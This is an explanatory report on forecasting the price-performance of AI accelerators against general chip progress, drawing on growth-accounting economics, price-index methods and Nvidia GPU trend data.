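# Forecasting the Price-Performance of AI Accelerators Separately from General Chip Progress

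## AI accelerators, price-performance and general chip progress

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical models behind chatbots and image generators. The best known are Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs). Others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research organization Epoch AI.

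Buyers of AI accelerators care about price-performance, the amount of computing they get per dollar, which has grown by roughly 30 to 50 percent a year, depending on the measure. Chips in general have been improving for six decades, though their prices now fall more slowly than they used to. Forecasting accelerators separately requires estimating how much of their trend comes from this general progress and how much is specific to accelerators.

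### What an accelerator consists of

The main part of an accelerator is the logic die, a piece of silicon cut from a larger disc (the wafer) and covered with transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. On an Nvidia die, these circuits form many small arithmetic cores that work in parallel. Since 2017, Nvidia has also included Tensor Cores, which multiply whole grids of numbers at once. The first version could multiply two 4-by-4 grids and add a third, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one tick of the chip's clock (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Tensor Cores speed up neural networks, which consist largely of such multiplications.

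The cores need a steady supply of data, most of which is stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the logic die. HBM has a capacity, measured in gigabytes, and a bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can pass to the die. According to Epoch AI, HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which fabricates nearly all leading accelerators, joins the die and the memory stacks in a single package. A package can hold more than one logic die. Chipmaking equipment can pattern only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's dies had grown close to that limit, so with its Blackwell generation of 2024 the company moved from single-die to multi-die GPUs, with a fast custom link between the dies. (A few of its boards from the 2010s had also combined several dies, but older ones such as the K80 relied on a much slower connection.)

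Large AI models need many accelerators working together, and the interconnect carries data between them. Nvidia's interconnect is called NVLink. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the Nvidia H100, released in 2022, with 80 gigabytes of HBM and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The newer B200 has 180 gigabytes and 8 terabytes per second.

An accelerator's estimated price depends on which components are counted as part of it. When Epoch AI estimates the cost of producing one, it includes the logic die, packaging, HBM and smaller parts such as the board, but excludes network switches, host processors, cooling and the building. For an older estimate of performance per dollar, Epoch AI instead divided the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight.

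### Operations, number formats and process nodes

Engineers usually measure an accelerator's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers (the computer's version of numbers with a decimal point) counts as one operation, so a multiply-and-add step counts as two. Manufacturers publish peak figures, which assume that every core is busy all the time. Real programs often run slower, for instance because the memory cannot deliver numbers fast enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues still use peak figures because benchmark results are not available for every Nvidia GPU from 2007 to 2025.

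The amount of work in an operation, however, depends on the number format, which is the way the chip stores each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16 and FP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but halving them roughly doubles the number of operations per second. Over the past decade AI developers have learned to use 8 or even 4 bits, which leaves little room for further cuts. A forecaster who compares an old chip's FP32 speed with a new chip's FP4 speed will therefore project the gain from using fewer bits into the future, even though little of it remains.

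Researchers commonly account for differences in number format in two ways. Del Sozzo and colleagues hold the format fixed and compare FP16 with FP16. In its August 2026 measure of performance per dollar, Epoch AI multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision keeps the same score.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. For decades, each new node made the smallest features on a chip about 30 percent shorter. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each transistor took up about half the area, and about twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon. Nodes are named after a length in nanometers, but the names stopped matching actual lengths on the chip long ago. For example, the journalist Samuel K. Moore points out in *The Node Is Nonsense* that at Intel's 22-nanometer node, the transistor gates were 26 nanometers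 long and the fins that carry the current were 8 nanometers wide.

A new node no longer doubles chip density. TSMC's 2-nanometer node, which entered volume production in 2025, is a little over 1.15 times as dense as the 3-nanometer node before it. Yeap and Lin, who describe the technology for TSMC, call this increase, together with either 15 percent more speed or 30 percent less power, a "full node benefit."

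### Moore's law

Moore's law, the best-known statement of general chip progress, was originally about the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component. People often take it to mean that the price of computing halves every couple of years, which is a broader claim. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains that putting more components on a chip spreads its cost over more of them but also makes a defect more likely. The lowest-cost number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. By then the law was becoming a target that the industry worked to meet.

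The economist Kenneth Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, connects density to cost with an identity:

*cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor*

If a new node halves the area per transistor every three years and the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays about the same, the cost of a transistor falls by 21 percent a year. With a new node every two years, it falls by almost 30 percent a year. The assumption of constant processing cost roughly held until the early 2000s, but not afterward. Intel's figures, which Flamm reproduces, show that the area per transistor fell by 96 percent from 2002 to 2014, while the cost of processing a square millimeter rose by a factor of 2.5. The cost per transistor therefore fell by 89 percent, or about 17 percent a year.

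A reliable forecast of cost per transistor would not be enough to forecast performance per dollar, partly because more transistors do not automatically make a faster chip. Smaller transistors used to switch faster, but around 2004 the heat they gave off stopped clock speeds from rising. Flamm finds that the benchmark scores of Intel desktop processors rose by about 60 percent a year in the late 1990s but only 17 to 25 percent a year between 2005 and 2016. Growth slowed even though Intel kept introducing new nodes every two years until 2014.

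In a perfectly competitive industry, a dollar saved in production becomes a dollar off the price, but a seller with market power may pass on more or less than that. Performance can also rise with no change in density, as it did when Nvidia added Tensor Cores and support for shorter number formats.

Some of the confusion comes from the term "price-performance Moore's Law." The forecasting project AI Impacts noted in 2017 that people sometimes use it for a trend in which computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years, or 78 percent a year. For the cheapest hardware of the time, the project found much slower growth of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or roughly 15 to 26 percent a year. A forecast based on the older trend would have predicted cheap hardware for AI years too early.

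### Price-performance and how to convert it

Price-performance is performance divided by price, for example operations per second per dollar. Nvidia's flagship accelerator cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but by Epoch AI's figures the H100 delivers seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The inverse of price-performance is a quality-adjusted price, which is what a buyer pays for a fixed amount of computing.

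Authors report the same trend in several forms. If price-performance grows at a yearly rate *g*, then

*doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)*

*annual fall in the quality-adjusted price = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + g)*

If price-performance grows 37 percent a year, its doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.315, or about 2.2 years. A fixed amount of computing then costs 1 ÷ 1.37 = 0.73 of what it did a year earlier, so its price falls by about 27 percent a year.

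| Growth in price-performance per year | Doubling time | Annual price fall | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 years | 23% | 3.7 times |
| 37% | 2.2 years | 27% | 4.8 times |
| 41% | 2.0 years | 29% | 5.6 times |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 33% | 7.3 times |

Growth rates also have to be divided, not subtracted. Del Sozzo and colleagues look at the top-performing Nvidia data-center GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. Peak FP16 performance rose by 68.7 percent a year and the release price by 22.7 percent. Subtracting one from the other suggests that price-performance grew by 46 percent a year. The correct figure is 1.687 ÷ 1.227 = 1.37, or growth of 37 percent. (Logarithms of growth factors can be subtracted, which is one reason economists prefer them.)

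Estimates of price-performance growth also depend on whether prices are adjusted for inflation. For accelerators sold since 2023, Epoch AI estimates growth of 49 percent a year with the adjustment and 45 percent without it.

### Four nested levels

AI accelerators are a type of semiconductor, a category that also includes memory chips and phone processors. Semiconductors are in turn grouped under equipment, which covers the machines, vehicles and computers that firms buy to produce other things. Equipment is part of the whole economy, which has a general price level and an overall level of productivity. These categories don't nest perfectly, because many semiconductors end up in phones and cars that households buy, but economists and statistical agencies usually group prices this way.

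Arithmetic alone gives no reason to think that the price trend for all chips is enough to forecast the trend for accelerators, because a price index for a group is an average. Suppose that accelerators made up a fifth of spending on chips, and that in one year their quality-adjusted price fell by 27 percent while the price of all other chips fell by 5 percent. The average would fall by 9.4 percent, the same as if every chip, including accelerators, had become 9.4 percent cheaper.

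The argument for using the general trend is that accelerators and other chips improve for some of the same reasons. TSMC makes both accelerators and smartphone chips, and both gain when it improves its manufacturing process. The companies that make HBM for accelerators also supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles. In 2025, demand for AI chips in turn pushed up prices in all three industries.

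The accelerator gap is the growth rate of accelerator price-performance minus that of a chosen baseline for chips in general. If the gap were stable, a forecaster could simply predict the baseline's growth rate and add the gap. If it varies, the forecaster has to know what causes it and whether those causes will last.

### Who needs the forecast

Some people use price-performance forecasts to predict training compute, the total number of operations that goes into training an AI model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the two gives yearly growth of about 1.43-fold in compute per dollar of training cost. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an estimate that attributes about 40 percent of the growth in compute to using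 more chips, 33 percent to training for longer and 27 percent to higher-performance chips. But anyone who wants to know how much compute a budget will buy has to assume a rate of price-performance growth. After five years, the same budget buys 3.7 times as much compute if price-performance grows 30 percent a year, and 7.3 times as much if it grows 49 percent.

The historical trend behind the forecast also matters to researchers who study algorithmic progress, because they have to separate it from hardware gains. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in AI that comes from better methods rather than from better or more hardware. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) make this separation for the price of running language models between April 2024 and November 2025. They concentrate on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should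 keep prices for these models close to the cost of running them. Among the most cost-effective open-weight models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on a science test and 4.7 on a mathematics test. After removing the fall in hardware prices, they estimate algorithmic progress at around a factor of 3 a year.

Gundlach and colleagues' calculation has the conversion problem described above. For hardware, they take an Epoch AI estimate titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year," treat it as a 30 percent fall in cost, and multiply by 0.70. But a 30 percent gain in performance per dollar is a 23 percent fall in cost, so they should have divided by 1.30. That would raise their results from 3.2 and 3.3 to 3.5 and 3.6. With Epoch AI's newer rate of 49 percent, which covers roughly the same years, both results are about 3.1.

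This changes their conclusion little, because the statistical uncertainty is far larger, with a 90 percent interval for the science test of 1.5 to 6.8. The same mistake would matter more in a long-range forecast. Over ten years, price-performance rises 14-fold if it grows by 30 percent a year, but 35-fold if the price of the same performance falls by 30 percent a year.

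## How economists separate technical change in investment goods from economy-wide trends

Economists faced a similar problem long before AI accelerators existed. Machines and computers were improving faster than most other goods, and they wanted to know how much economic growth came from this faster improvement and how much from progress across the whole economy. Economists call the faster improvement investment-specific technical change, which is progress that makes capital goods (goods firms buy to produce other things) cheaper or better relative to consumption goods.

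Economists usually measure technical change in investment goods by dividing the price of equipment by the price of consumption goods. Fisher, in *The new view of growth and business cycles*, illustrates this with restaurant meals. A machine that makes a certain number of bicycles would have cost fewer meals in 1998 than in 1958. If the technology for making machines improves while the technology for making meals stays the same, machines become more plentiful relative to meals, and their price in meals falls. Using the relative price removes general inflation and, under certain assumptions, the technical progress that equipment makers share with everyone else.

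### A model with two kinds of progress

The standard version of the method comes from Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*. Their model can be reduced to three equations, as Oulton (2004), in *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting*, shows:

*output = consumption + investment = z × f(capital, labor)*

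*new capital = q × investment*

*change in the capital stock = new capital − depreciation*

The function *f* gives the output firms get from their capital and labor. People can consume this output or invest it. Investment here means the consumption they give up, so forgoing 1,000 meals is an investment of 1,000 meals, whatever machines they get in return.

Technical progress can raise either *z* or *q*. A higher *z* means the same capital and labor produce more output, whether people consume it or invest it. Greenwood and colleagues call this neutral technical change. A higher *q* means each unit of forgone consumption yields more capital, which is investment-specific technical change. If *q* doubles, the 1,000 meals might buy two machines instead of one, or one machine that does twice the work. The model treats these cases as equivalent because it counts capital in units of constant quality.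 Likewise, *q* for accelerators doubles if a new chip runs twice as fast at the old price, or if the old chip sells for half as much.

### Why a relative price can measure *q*

Nobody observes *q* directly, but under two assumptions it can be read off from prices. Suppose that some firms make consumption goods and others make equipment, and that both combine capital and labor in the same proportions. They differ only in productivity, the amount they produce from one bundle of capital and labor. Let *C* be the productivity of the consumption-goods makers and *E* that of the equipment makers. Both hire workers and rent capital in the same markets, so a bundle costs each of them the same amount, *b*. A unit of consumption goods then costs *b ÷ C* to make, and a unit of equipment costs *b ÷ E*. If competition also keeps prices equal to costs,

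*price of consumption ÷ price of equipment = (b ÷ C) ÷ (b ÷ E) = E ÷ C*

The ratio on the left is *q*, the number of units of equipment a buyer gets for one unit of consumption. So *q* is the inverse of the relative price of equipment, and it equals the productivity of equipment makers relative to that of consumption-goods makers.

The cost of the bundle cancels out, so higher wages, which raise both prices in the same proportion, leave *q* unchanged. An invention that makes both groups of firms 2 percent more productive also leaves *q* unchanged. Only a difference in productivity growth between the two groups changes *q*. Oulton also shows that *z* equals *C*, so "neutral" progress is productivity growth in making consumption goods.

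Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent annual growth in inflation-adjusted price-performance for recent accelerators is in effect a growth rate of *q* for one kind of equipment. The accelerator gap is the same kind of comparison, with general chips in place of consumption goods.

### How much growth comes from better equipment

In their full model, Greenwood and colleagues distinguish equipment from structures such as factories and offices, and assume that only equipment has investment-specific progress. Oulton reports their estimates that *q* grew 3.21 percent a year and *z* grew 0.39 percent a year in the United States from 1954 to 1990. At that growth rate of *q*, giving up the same amount of consumption yielded about three times as much equipment in 1990 as in 1954.

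To get from there to economic growth, they need to know how strongly output responds to capital. They estimate that 1 percent more equipment raises output by 0.17 percent, and 1 percent more structures raises it by 0.13 percent. Long-run growth in consumption per hour of work is then

*(0.39 + 0.17 × 3.21) ÷ (1 − 0.17 − 0.13) = 0.94 ÷ 0.70 = 1.34 percent a year*

Dividing by 0.70 accounts for feedback, since higher output allows more investment, which raises output again. Of the 0.94 in the numerator, 0.55 comes from *q*, which is the basis for their best-known result, that investment-specific technical change produced 58 percent of growth.

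This result depends heavily on the price data. Greenwood and colleagues took equipment prices from a 1990 study by the economist Robert Gordon, who had corrected the official US price indexes for quality improvements they missed. Gordon's prices fall much faster than the official ones. His series ends in 1983, so Greenwood and colleagues extended it to 1990 by subtracting about 1.5 percentage points from the official index's annual growth rate.

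Oulton repeats the calculation with productivity figures from the economists Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who relied on official prices, and finds that *q* grows by only 1.23 percent a year. He also compares two ways of measuring the contribution of *q*. Conventional growth accounting measures its share of current productivity growth and weights *q* by equipment spending as a share of output, which was 7.3 percent in the data of Greenwood and colleagues. Greenwood and colleagues instead measured its share of long-run growth, including the effect of the extra capital that progress brings about, which gives *q* a weight of 17 percent.

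| Contribution of investment-specific change | Gordon's prices, 1954–90 | Official prices, 1958–96 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of productivity growth | 38% | 26% |
| Share of long-run growth in consumption per hour | 58% | 37% |

Oulton attributes the disagreement mainly to data, but by these figures the choice of question matters about as much. Switching to official prices lowers the share from 58 percent to 37 percent, and switching instead to the conventional question lowers it to 38 percent. He accepts that there is a theoretical case for the long-run measure, because without the technical progress much of the extra capital would not exist.

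Cummins and Violante (2002), in *Investment-Specific Technical Change in the US (1947-2000)*, extended Gordon's corrections by extrapolating his estimates of the bias in official price indexes to build quality-adjusted prices for 24 types of equipment and software. They found that quality improved by 4 percent a year over the postwar period and by more than 6 percent a year in the 1990s. This extrapolation is reliable only if the bias in the official indexes stays the same. Gourio and Rognlie (2020), in *Capital Heterogeneity and Investment Prices*, point out that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis has since considerably refined its price measurement. Applying the old correction to newer official data could therefore count the same quality improvement twice.

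### Averages over very different assets

A single growth rate for equipment also hides large differences between products. Gourio and Rognlie find that the price of US investment goods relative to consumption goods fell by 1.04 percent a year from 1970 to 2017. Computers contributed 0.59 percentage points of this decline, though they made up only 3.5 percent of investment spending. Communication equipment contributed 0.26 points and software 0.24. Without these three categories, the relative price of investment goods would not have fallen. The relative price of computers fell by a factor of about 3,000 over the period, or roughly 16 percent a year, while that of buildings rose.

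With trends this far apart, the average depends on the weights. Official investment price indexes weight each type of capital by yearly spending. This gives computers a large weight because firms replace them often, even though computers were only about 0.5 percent of the capital in use by value. When Gourio and Rognlie instead weight prices by the value of the capital stock, which consists mostly of buildings, the relative price of capital rises by 0.23 percent a year.

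For explaining long-run growth, they show that neither set of weights is correct. What matters is how much each type of capital contributes to production, and in a competitive market this equals its rental cost:

*yearly rental cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate − growth rate of the price)*

An asset whose price is falling is expensive to use relative to its purchase price, because its owner loses money by holding it. Rental weights therefore give computers a larger weight than their share of the capital stock, but a smaller one than their share of spending. With rental weights, the relative price of capital falls by 0.41 percent a year, and investment-specific change explains 17 percent of the growth in output per hour, compared with 44 percent when Gourio and Rognlie use spending weights.

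Gourio and Rognlie's paper is a preliminary draft, and its criticism applies only partly to Greenwood and colleagues, who treated equipment and structures as separate kinds of capital. Gourio and Rognlie acknowledge that this separation removes part of the error. It does not account for differences within equipment.

A baseline for chips has the same weighting problem. If most of the decline in a chip price index comes from a few fast-improving products, the baseline changes when their weights change, even if every product keeps improving at its old rate.

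### When buildings become more expensive

*Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Choi and Lee, 2026) shows that in high-income countries the relative price of structures has risen while that of equipment has fallen. Greenwood and colleagues had assumed that investment-specific technology for structures neither improved nor worsened, which was too generous. The rise in structures prices was particularly steep in the United States. The decline in US equipment prices after 1970 came largely from information technology, but the increase in structures prices after 1990 affected every category of building.

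Choi and Lee estimate how the prices of equipment and structures affect growth, using a model in which both production and research need equipment and structures. For the United States since 1970, cheaper equipment adds 1.32 percentage points a year to growth in output per person, and more expensive structures subtract 0.50 points. Most of the loss, 0.38 points, occurs because the economy has fewer structures relative to its output. The rest comes from costlier research facilities and fewer resources for innovation.

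The loss may be smaller, for two reasons. First, official statistics may miss improvements in the quality of buildings and so overstate how much their prices have risen. Choi and Lee put the upper limit of this error at about half a percentage point a year, and an error that large would cut the loss from 0.50 to about 0.25 points. Second, allowing firms to substitute other inputs for buildings reduces the loss to about 0.4 points. Even with the full loss, equipment has a large positive net effect, so the central claim of Greenwood and colleagues holds, though in weaker form.

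The price of one capital good can therefore be a poor guide for forecasting the cost of a complete facility. Accelerators need buildings, and if buildings become more expensive, a data center's computing power per dollar will grow more slowly than that of the chips inside it.

### When producers use different inputs

Deriving *q* from prices also required assuming that equipment makers and consumption-goods makers use capital and labor in the same proportions. Oulton shows how the method can fail when the proportions differ. Suppose that productivity grows equally fast in both sectors, but equipment makers use more capital and less labor. If wages rise faster than the cost of renting capital, consumption goods become more expensive relative to equipment. An economist looking only at prices would mistake this change for investment-specific progress.

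As an invented example, suppose labor is 70 percent of the cost of consumption goods and 60 percent of the cost of equipment, and wages rise by 3 percent a year while rental costs stay flat. The cost of consumption goods then rises by 2.1 percent a year and the cost of equipment by 1.8 percent, so *q* appears to grow by 0.3 percent a year.

To measure the error in practice, Basu, Fernald and colleagues (2013), in *Sector-Specific Technical Change*, estimated productivity in 35 US industries. They combined these estimates with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to calculate the productivity behind each type of final good. Between 1950 and 2005, the productivity of equipment relative to that of nondurable goods and services rose on average about 0.5 percentage points a year faster than prices implied.

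In these data, the error is in the opposite direction from Oulton's example. Equipment makers use relatively more labor, so rising wages hid part of their progress. Changes in input prices explain about two-thirds of the error, and rising sales taxes on consumer goods explain the rest.

Basu and colleagues conclude that economists should not estimate investment-specific technical change from relative prices. That is reasonable for equipment as a whole, where *q* grows by only 1 to 3 percent a year and an error of half a percentage point matters. Such an error matters much less for accelerators, whose price-performance grows by 30 percent a year or more. The comparison by Basu and colleagues can't show whether the price indexes are right, because economists calculate an industry's output by dividing its sales by a price index. A mistake in adjusting for quality would therefore distort both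 prices and measured productivity.

A larger concern is that relative prices hardly respond in the first few years after productivity improves, as Basu and colleagues find. Sellers may be slow to change prices, or may keep part of the savings as profit for a while. Relative prices therefore measure progress better over decades than over a few years, which is all that many accelerator estimates cover.

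### A formula that allows for inputs and markups

Economists can relax both assumptions, equal inputs and perfect competition, by writing out what determines a price. A price equals marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) times a markup. Marginal cost, in turn, equals the price of the inputs divided by productivity. Suppose one input of particular interest, such as chips, accounts for a share *s* of the cost. Then, to a close approximation,

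*change in log price = s × change in log price of that input + (1 − s) × change in log price of other inputs − growth in own productivity + change in log markup*

Economists call this the dual approach to measuring productivity because it uses prices where the ordinary approach uses quantities. The price must be adjusted for quality, so "own productivity" includes improvements in the product as well as savings in making it. A designer who gets more computing from the same silicon and engineering budget has raised productivity in this sense.

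An invented example shows how the formula works. Changes are measured in log points so that the parts add up, and one log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm. Suppose the quality-adjusted price of an accelerator falls by 30 log points in a year, which means the price falls by 26 percent and price-performance rises by 35 percent. Chip inputs make up 25 percent of the cost, and their price falls by 10 log points. Other input prices stay the same, and the markup rises by 5 log points.

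| Source of the price change | Log points |
|---|---|
| Cheaper chip inputs (25% of −10) | −2.5 |
| Other inputs | 0 |
| Own productivity | −32.5 |
| Higher markup | +5 |
| Total change in price | −30 |

The own-productivity figure is a residual, the amount needed to make the column's entries sum to the total. Here it is 32.5 points, more than the 30-point fall in price. Production costs fell by 35 points, but the seller kept 5 of them rather than passing them on to the buyer.

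An error in the markup changes the estimate of own productivity more than an equal error in the price of chip inputs. If chip inputs had become cheaper by 20 points instead of 10, the estimate would fall from 32.5 to 30 points, because the formula counts only a quarter of the difference. If the markup had risen by 10 points instead of 5, the estimate would rise by the full 5 points, to 37.5. Accelerator prices alone can't show which estimate is right, so a forecaster needs separate evidence on what the chips cost to make.

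Because own productivity is a remainder, it also includes effects other than new technology. Fisher discusses one of them, increasing returns to scale, where the cost per unit falls as producers make more, so a surge in demand can make equipment cheaper without any invention. Fisher thinks technical change better explains the behavior of US equipment prices. Still, accelerator makers have expanded production very quickly, and this calculation would count any savings from larger volumes as their own progress. There would be no further savings of this kind if production stopped growing.

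### Own and inherited progress

The formula separates own progress, which happens at the firms that design and assemble the product, from inherited progress, which reaches those firms through cheaper or better inputs. The two look the same to a buyer. In the example, accelerator makers contributed 32.5 points of own progress and inherited 2.5 points from their suppliers.

Much of the technical change that economists call investment-specific comes from productivity growth in the industries that investment goods rely on most. Bae (2025), in *Financial Development and Endogenous Investment-Specific Technical Change*, finds that the three most research-intensive US industries account for about 20 percent of the production of investment goods but only about 5 percent of the production of consumption goods. Investment goods therefore benefit more when those industries become more productive. In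 Bae's model, differences in productivity growth between industries explain 64 percent of the fall in the relative price of US investment goods from 1951 to 2017, and the remaining 36 percent is specific to investment goods.

A product can also benefit from progress made by its suppliers' suppliers. Basu and colleagues give the example of a car, which benefits from progress in steelmaking and, through steel, in iron mining. The gain passed on at each step is proportional to the input's share of the cost. Suppose chipmaking machines account for 40 percent of the cost of processed silicon, and silicon accounts for 25 percent of the cost of an accelerator. If the machines become 10 percent cheaper, silicon becomes 4 percent cheaper and accelerators become 1 percent cheaper.

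Some supply chains loop back on themselves. Chipmaking machines contain chips, for example, so better chips lower the cost of making chips. To add up all the rounds, Basu and colleagues use a table *B* of the share that each input has in the cost of each product. The total effect of an improvement is

*1 + B + B² + B³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − B)*

where, for many industries at once, *B* is a matrix, 1 stands for the identity matrix and the division is a matrix inverse. With a single industry that spends a fifth of its costs on its own products, *B* is 0.2. A 1 percent improvement lowers its price by 1 percent at first, then by another 0.2 percent as its inputs become cheaper, then by 0.04 percent, and so on, for a total of 1.25 percent.

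How much progress a forecaster credits to the suppliers of an accelerator designer such as Nvidia depends on how the forecaster measures the designer's inputs. In the Intel figures that Flamm reproduced for 2002 to 2014, the cost of processing a square millimeter of silicon rose by about 8 log points a year, while the cost of a transistor fell by about 18. If silicon is a quarter of an accelerator's cost, suppliers raised the accelerator's price by about 2 log points a year under the first measure and lowered it by about 4.6 under the second.

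This choice shifts 6.5 points a year between suppliers and designers with no change in the accelerator or its price. Measuring by area attributes the gain from smaller transistors to the accelerator designer, while measuring by transistor attributes it to the chip manufacturer. Measuring by transistor makes more sense for finding out what accelerators share with other chips, because the manufacturer sells the same improvement to many customers.

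### What this means for the accelerator gap

Forecasters can apply the formula once to accelerators and once to chips in general, and subtract. In log terms, with inherited progress defined as the price fall due to cheaper inputs,

*accelerator gap = difference in own progress + difference in inherited progress − difference in markup growth*

If each input made up the same share of costs for accelerators as for other chips, inherited progress would cancel out, as the cost of capital and labor did in the derivation of *q*. If markups also grew at the same rate, the gap would measure only the difference in own progress. A forecaster could then study accelerator design alone and take everything else from the general trend.

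When the same inputs make up different shares of the cost of accelerators and other chips, the gap can change even if accelerator design does not. In the example, the accelerator's price falls by 30 points a year. If the inputs make up 60 percent of the cost of other chips, a 10-point fall in input prices lowers that cost by 6 points. If chipmakers' own progress on these chips lowers it by another 4 points and markups stay constant, the price of other chips falls by 10 points and the gap is 20 points.

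Now suppose suppliers speed up and the inputs become 20 points cheaper each year. Accelerator prices fall by 32.5 points instead of 30, and other chip prices fall by 16 instead of 10. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.5, although accelerators are improving faster. A forecaster who added the old gap of 20 to the new baseline of 16 would predict a fall of 36 points, which is 3.5 points too high.

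A change in the markup can be just as misleading. In the original example, the accelerator maker's markup rises by 5 points every year, which cannot go on forever. If it stopped rising, accelerator prices would fall by 35 points a year instead of 30, and the gap would widen from 20 points to 25 with no change in technology.

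## Choosing a measure of general semiconductor progress

The accelerator gap depends heavily on which measure of general chip progress a forecaster picks. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) compares two price indexes for microprocessors, the general-purpose chips that run most computers. From 2009 to 2013, the official US index fell by 6 percent a year, while the paper's own index fell by 42 percent. These declines are equivalent to price-performance growth of 6 percent and 72 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure for Nvidia's accelerators is 37 percent, so accelerators were improving either much faster or much more slowly than ordinary processors, depending on the index.

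Other possible baselines are the price per bit of memory, the price foundries (contract chip manufacturers) charge per processed wafer, and the cost per transistor. Each covers a different part of the industry and accounts for quality differently.

### How matched-model and hedonic indexes work

*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives a case in which the two main index methods disagree. In 2015 Intel introduced the i5-6400 processor for $182. In early 2017 it introduced the replacement, the i5-7400, at the same price. The new chip had the same number of cores, the same cache (fast memory on the chip) and the same power rating, but its base clock speed was 11 percent higher, at 3.0 gigahertz instead of 2.7.

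A matched-model index tracks the prices of identical products over time. Each quarter, a statistician averages the price changes of the chips that were also on sale in the previous quarter. Suppose Intel always sells the i5-6400 for $182, then releases the faster i5-7400 and always sells it for $182 too. The index excludes the i5-7400 at first because it has no earlier price, and afterward records no change for either chip. The index therefore stays flat, although a buyer in 2017 gets a faster chip for the same money.

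This method works much better when sellers reprice old chips. If Intel had responded to the new chip by cutting the old chip's price to about $164, so that both offered the same speed per dollar, the matched-model index would have fallen 10 percent.

A hedonic index compares different chips by estimating what buyers pay for quality. The statistician collects the prices and performance of the chips on sale in two periods and fits an equation such as

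*log price = a + b × log performance + d × (0 in the first period, 1 in the second) + error*

The coefficient *b* measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip within the same period. The coefficient *d* measures how much the price of a chip with a given performance changed between the periods. The equation can include characteristics such as cores, cache and clock speed instead of performance.

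Suppose performance rises in proportion to clock speed and, among chips sold at the same time, 1 percent more performance costs 1 percent more (*b* = 1). At 2015 prices, the i5-7400 would have sold for $182 × 1.11 = $202. It actually sold for $182, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 10 percent.

If *b* were 2.6, the new chip would have been worth $239 at 2015 prices, and the same $182 would count as a 24 percent fall. In ordinary performance-per-dollar figures, including those for accelerators, *b* is 1, because a chip with twice the performance counts as exactly twice as much computing.

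### Why estimates for the same processors differ

Byrne and colleagues attribute the problem with the official index, which then used matched models, to a change in Intel's pricing. Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor from 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, but did so for only about 20 percent of those it released from 2010 to 2012. Intel may have begun giving large customers unpublished discounts on older chips, or it may have held prices and let buyers move to newer models. Either way, the list prices of old chips are a poor guide to what most buyers pay, so Byrne and colleagues use only the prices from each chip's first four quarters.

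They measure quality with SPEC scores, which record how fast a processor completes a set of standard tasks, and have scores for 177 Intel desktop models. They fit a separate equation to each pair of neighboring years and link the results. They also try several alternatives:

| Annual price change | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official microprocessor index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
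| Hedonic, SPEC scores, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, chip characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The indexes roughly agree until 2004. After 2009, the official index falls 6 percent a year, a hedonic index based on chip characteristics falls 14 percent, and a hedonic index based on SPEC scores falls 42 percent. The measure of quality therefore matters more here than the choice between matched-model and hedonic methods.

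Byrne and colleagues prefer SPEC scores because clock speeds stalled after 2004 while Intel kept improving its processors in other ways. The version based on characteristics implies that quality did not improve at all from 2010 to 2013, which they find implausible. They also point out that the average list price of new processors fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, before adjusting for better performance. This is evidence against the official figure of 6 percent, but it covers only processors with SPEC scores. The average entry price of those processors fell from $511 in 2000–04 to $210 in 2010–13, while the average for processors without scores fell only from $198 to $170.

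Flamm concludes that the 42 percent figure is most likely an artifact of variables missing from the equation. Features such as cache affect a chip's production cost as well as its speed, so he thinks they belong in the equation even if a benchmark captures performance perfectly. Byrne and colleagues tried including both SPEC scores and characteristics, but the results were erratic. The coefficient on SPEC scores was positive and statistically significant in slightly less than half of the regressions, and significantly negative in two.

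Flamm's own hedonic index for Intel desktop processors, which uses detailed characteristics and both retail and list prices, shows a marked slowdown in price declines. He also finds a slowdown for memory chips and foundry-made chips, which Intel's pricing policy can't explain.

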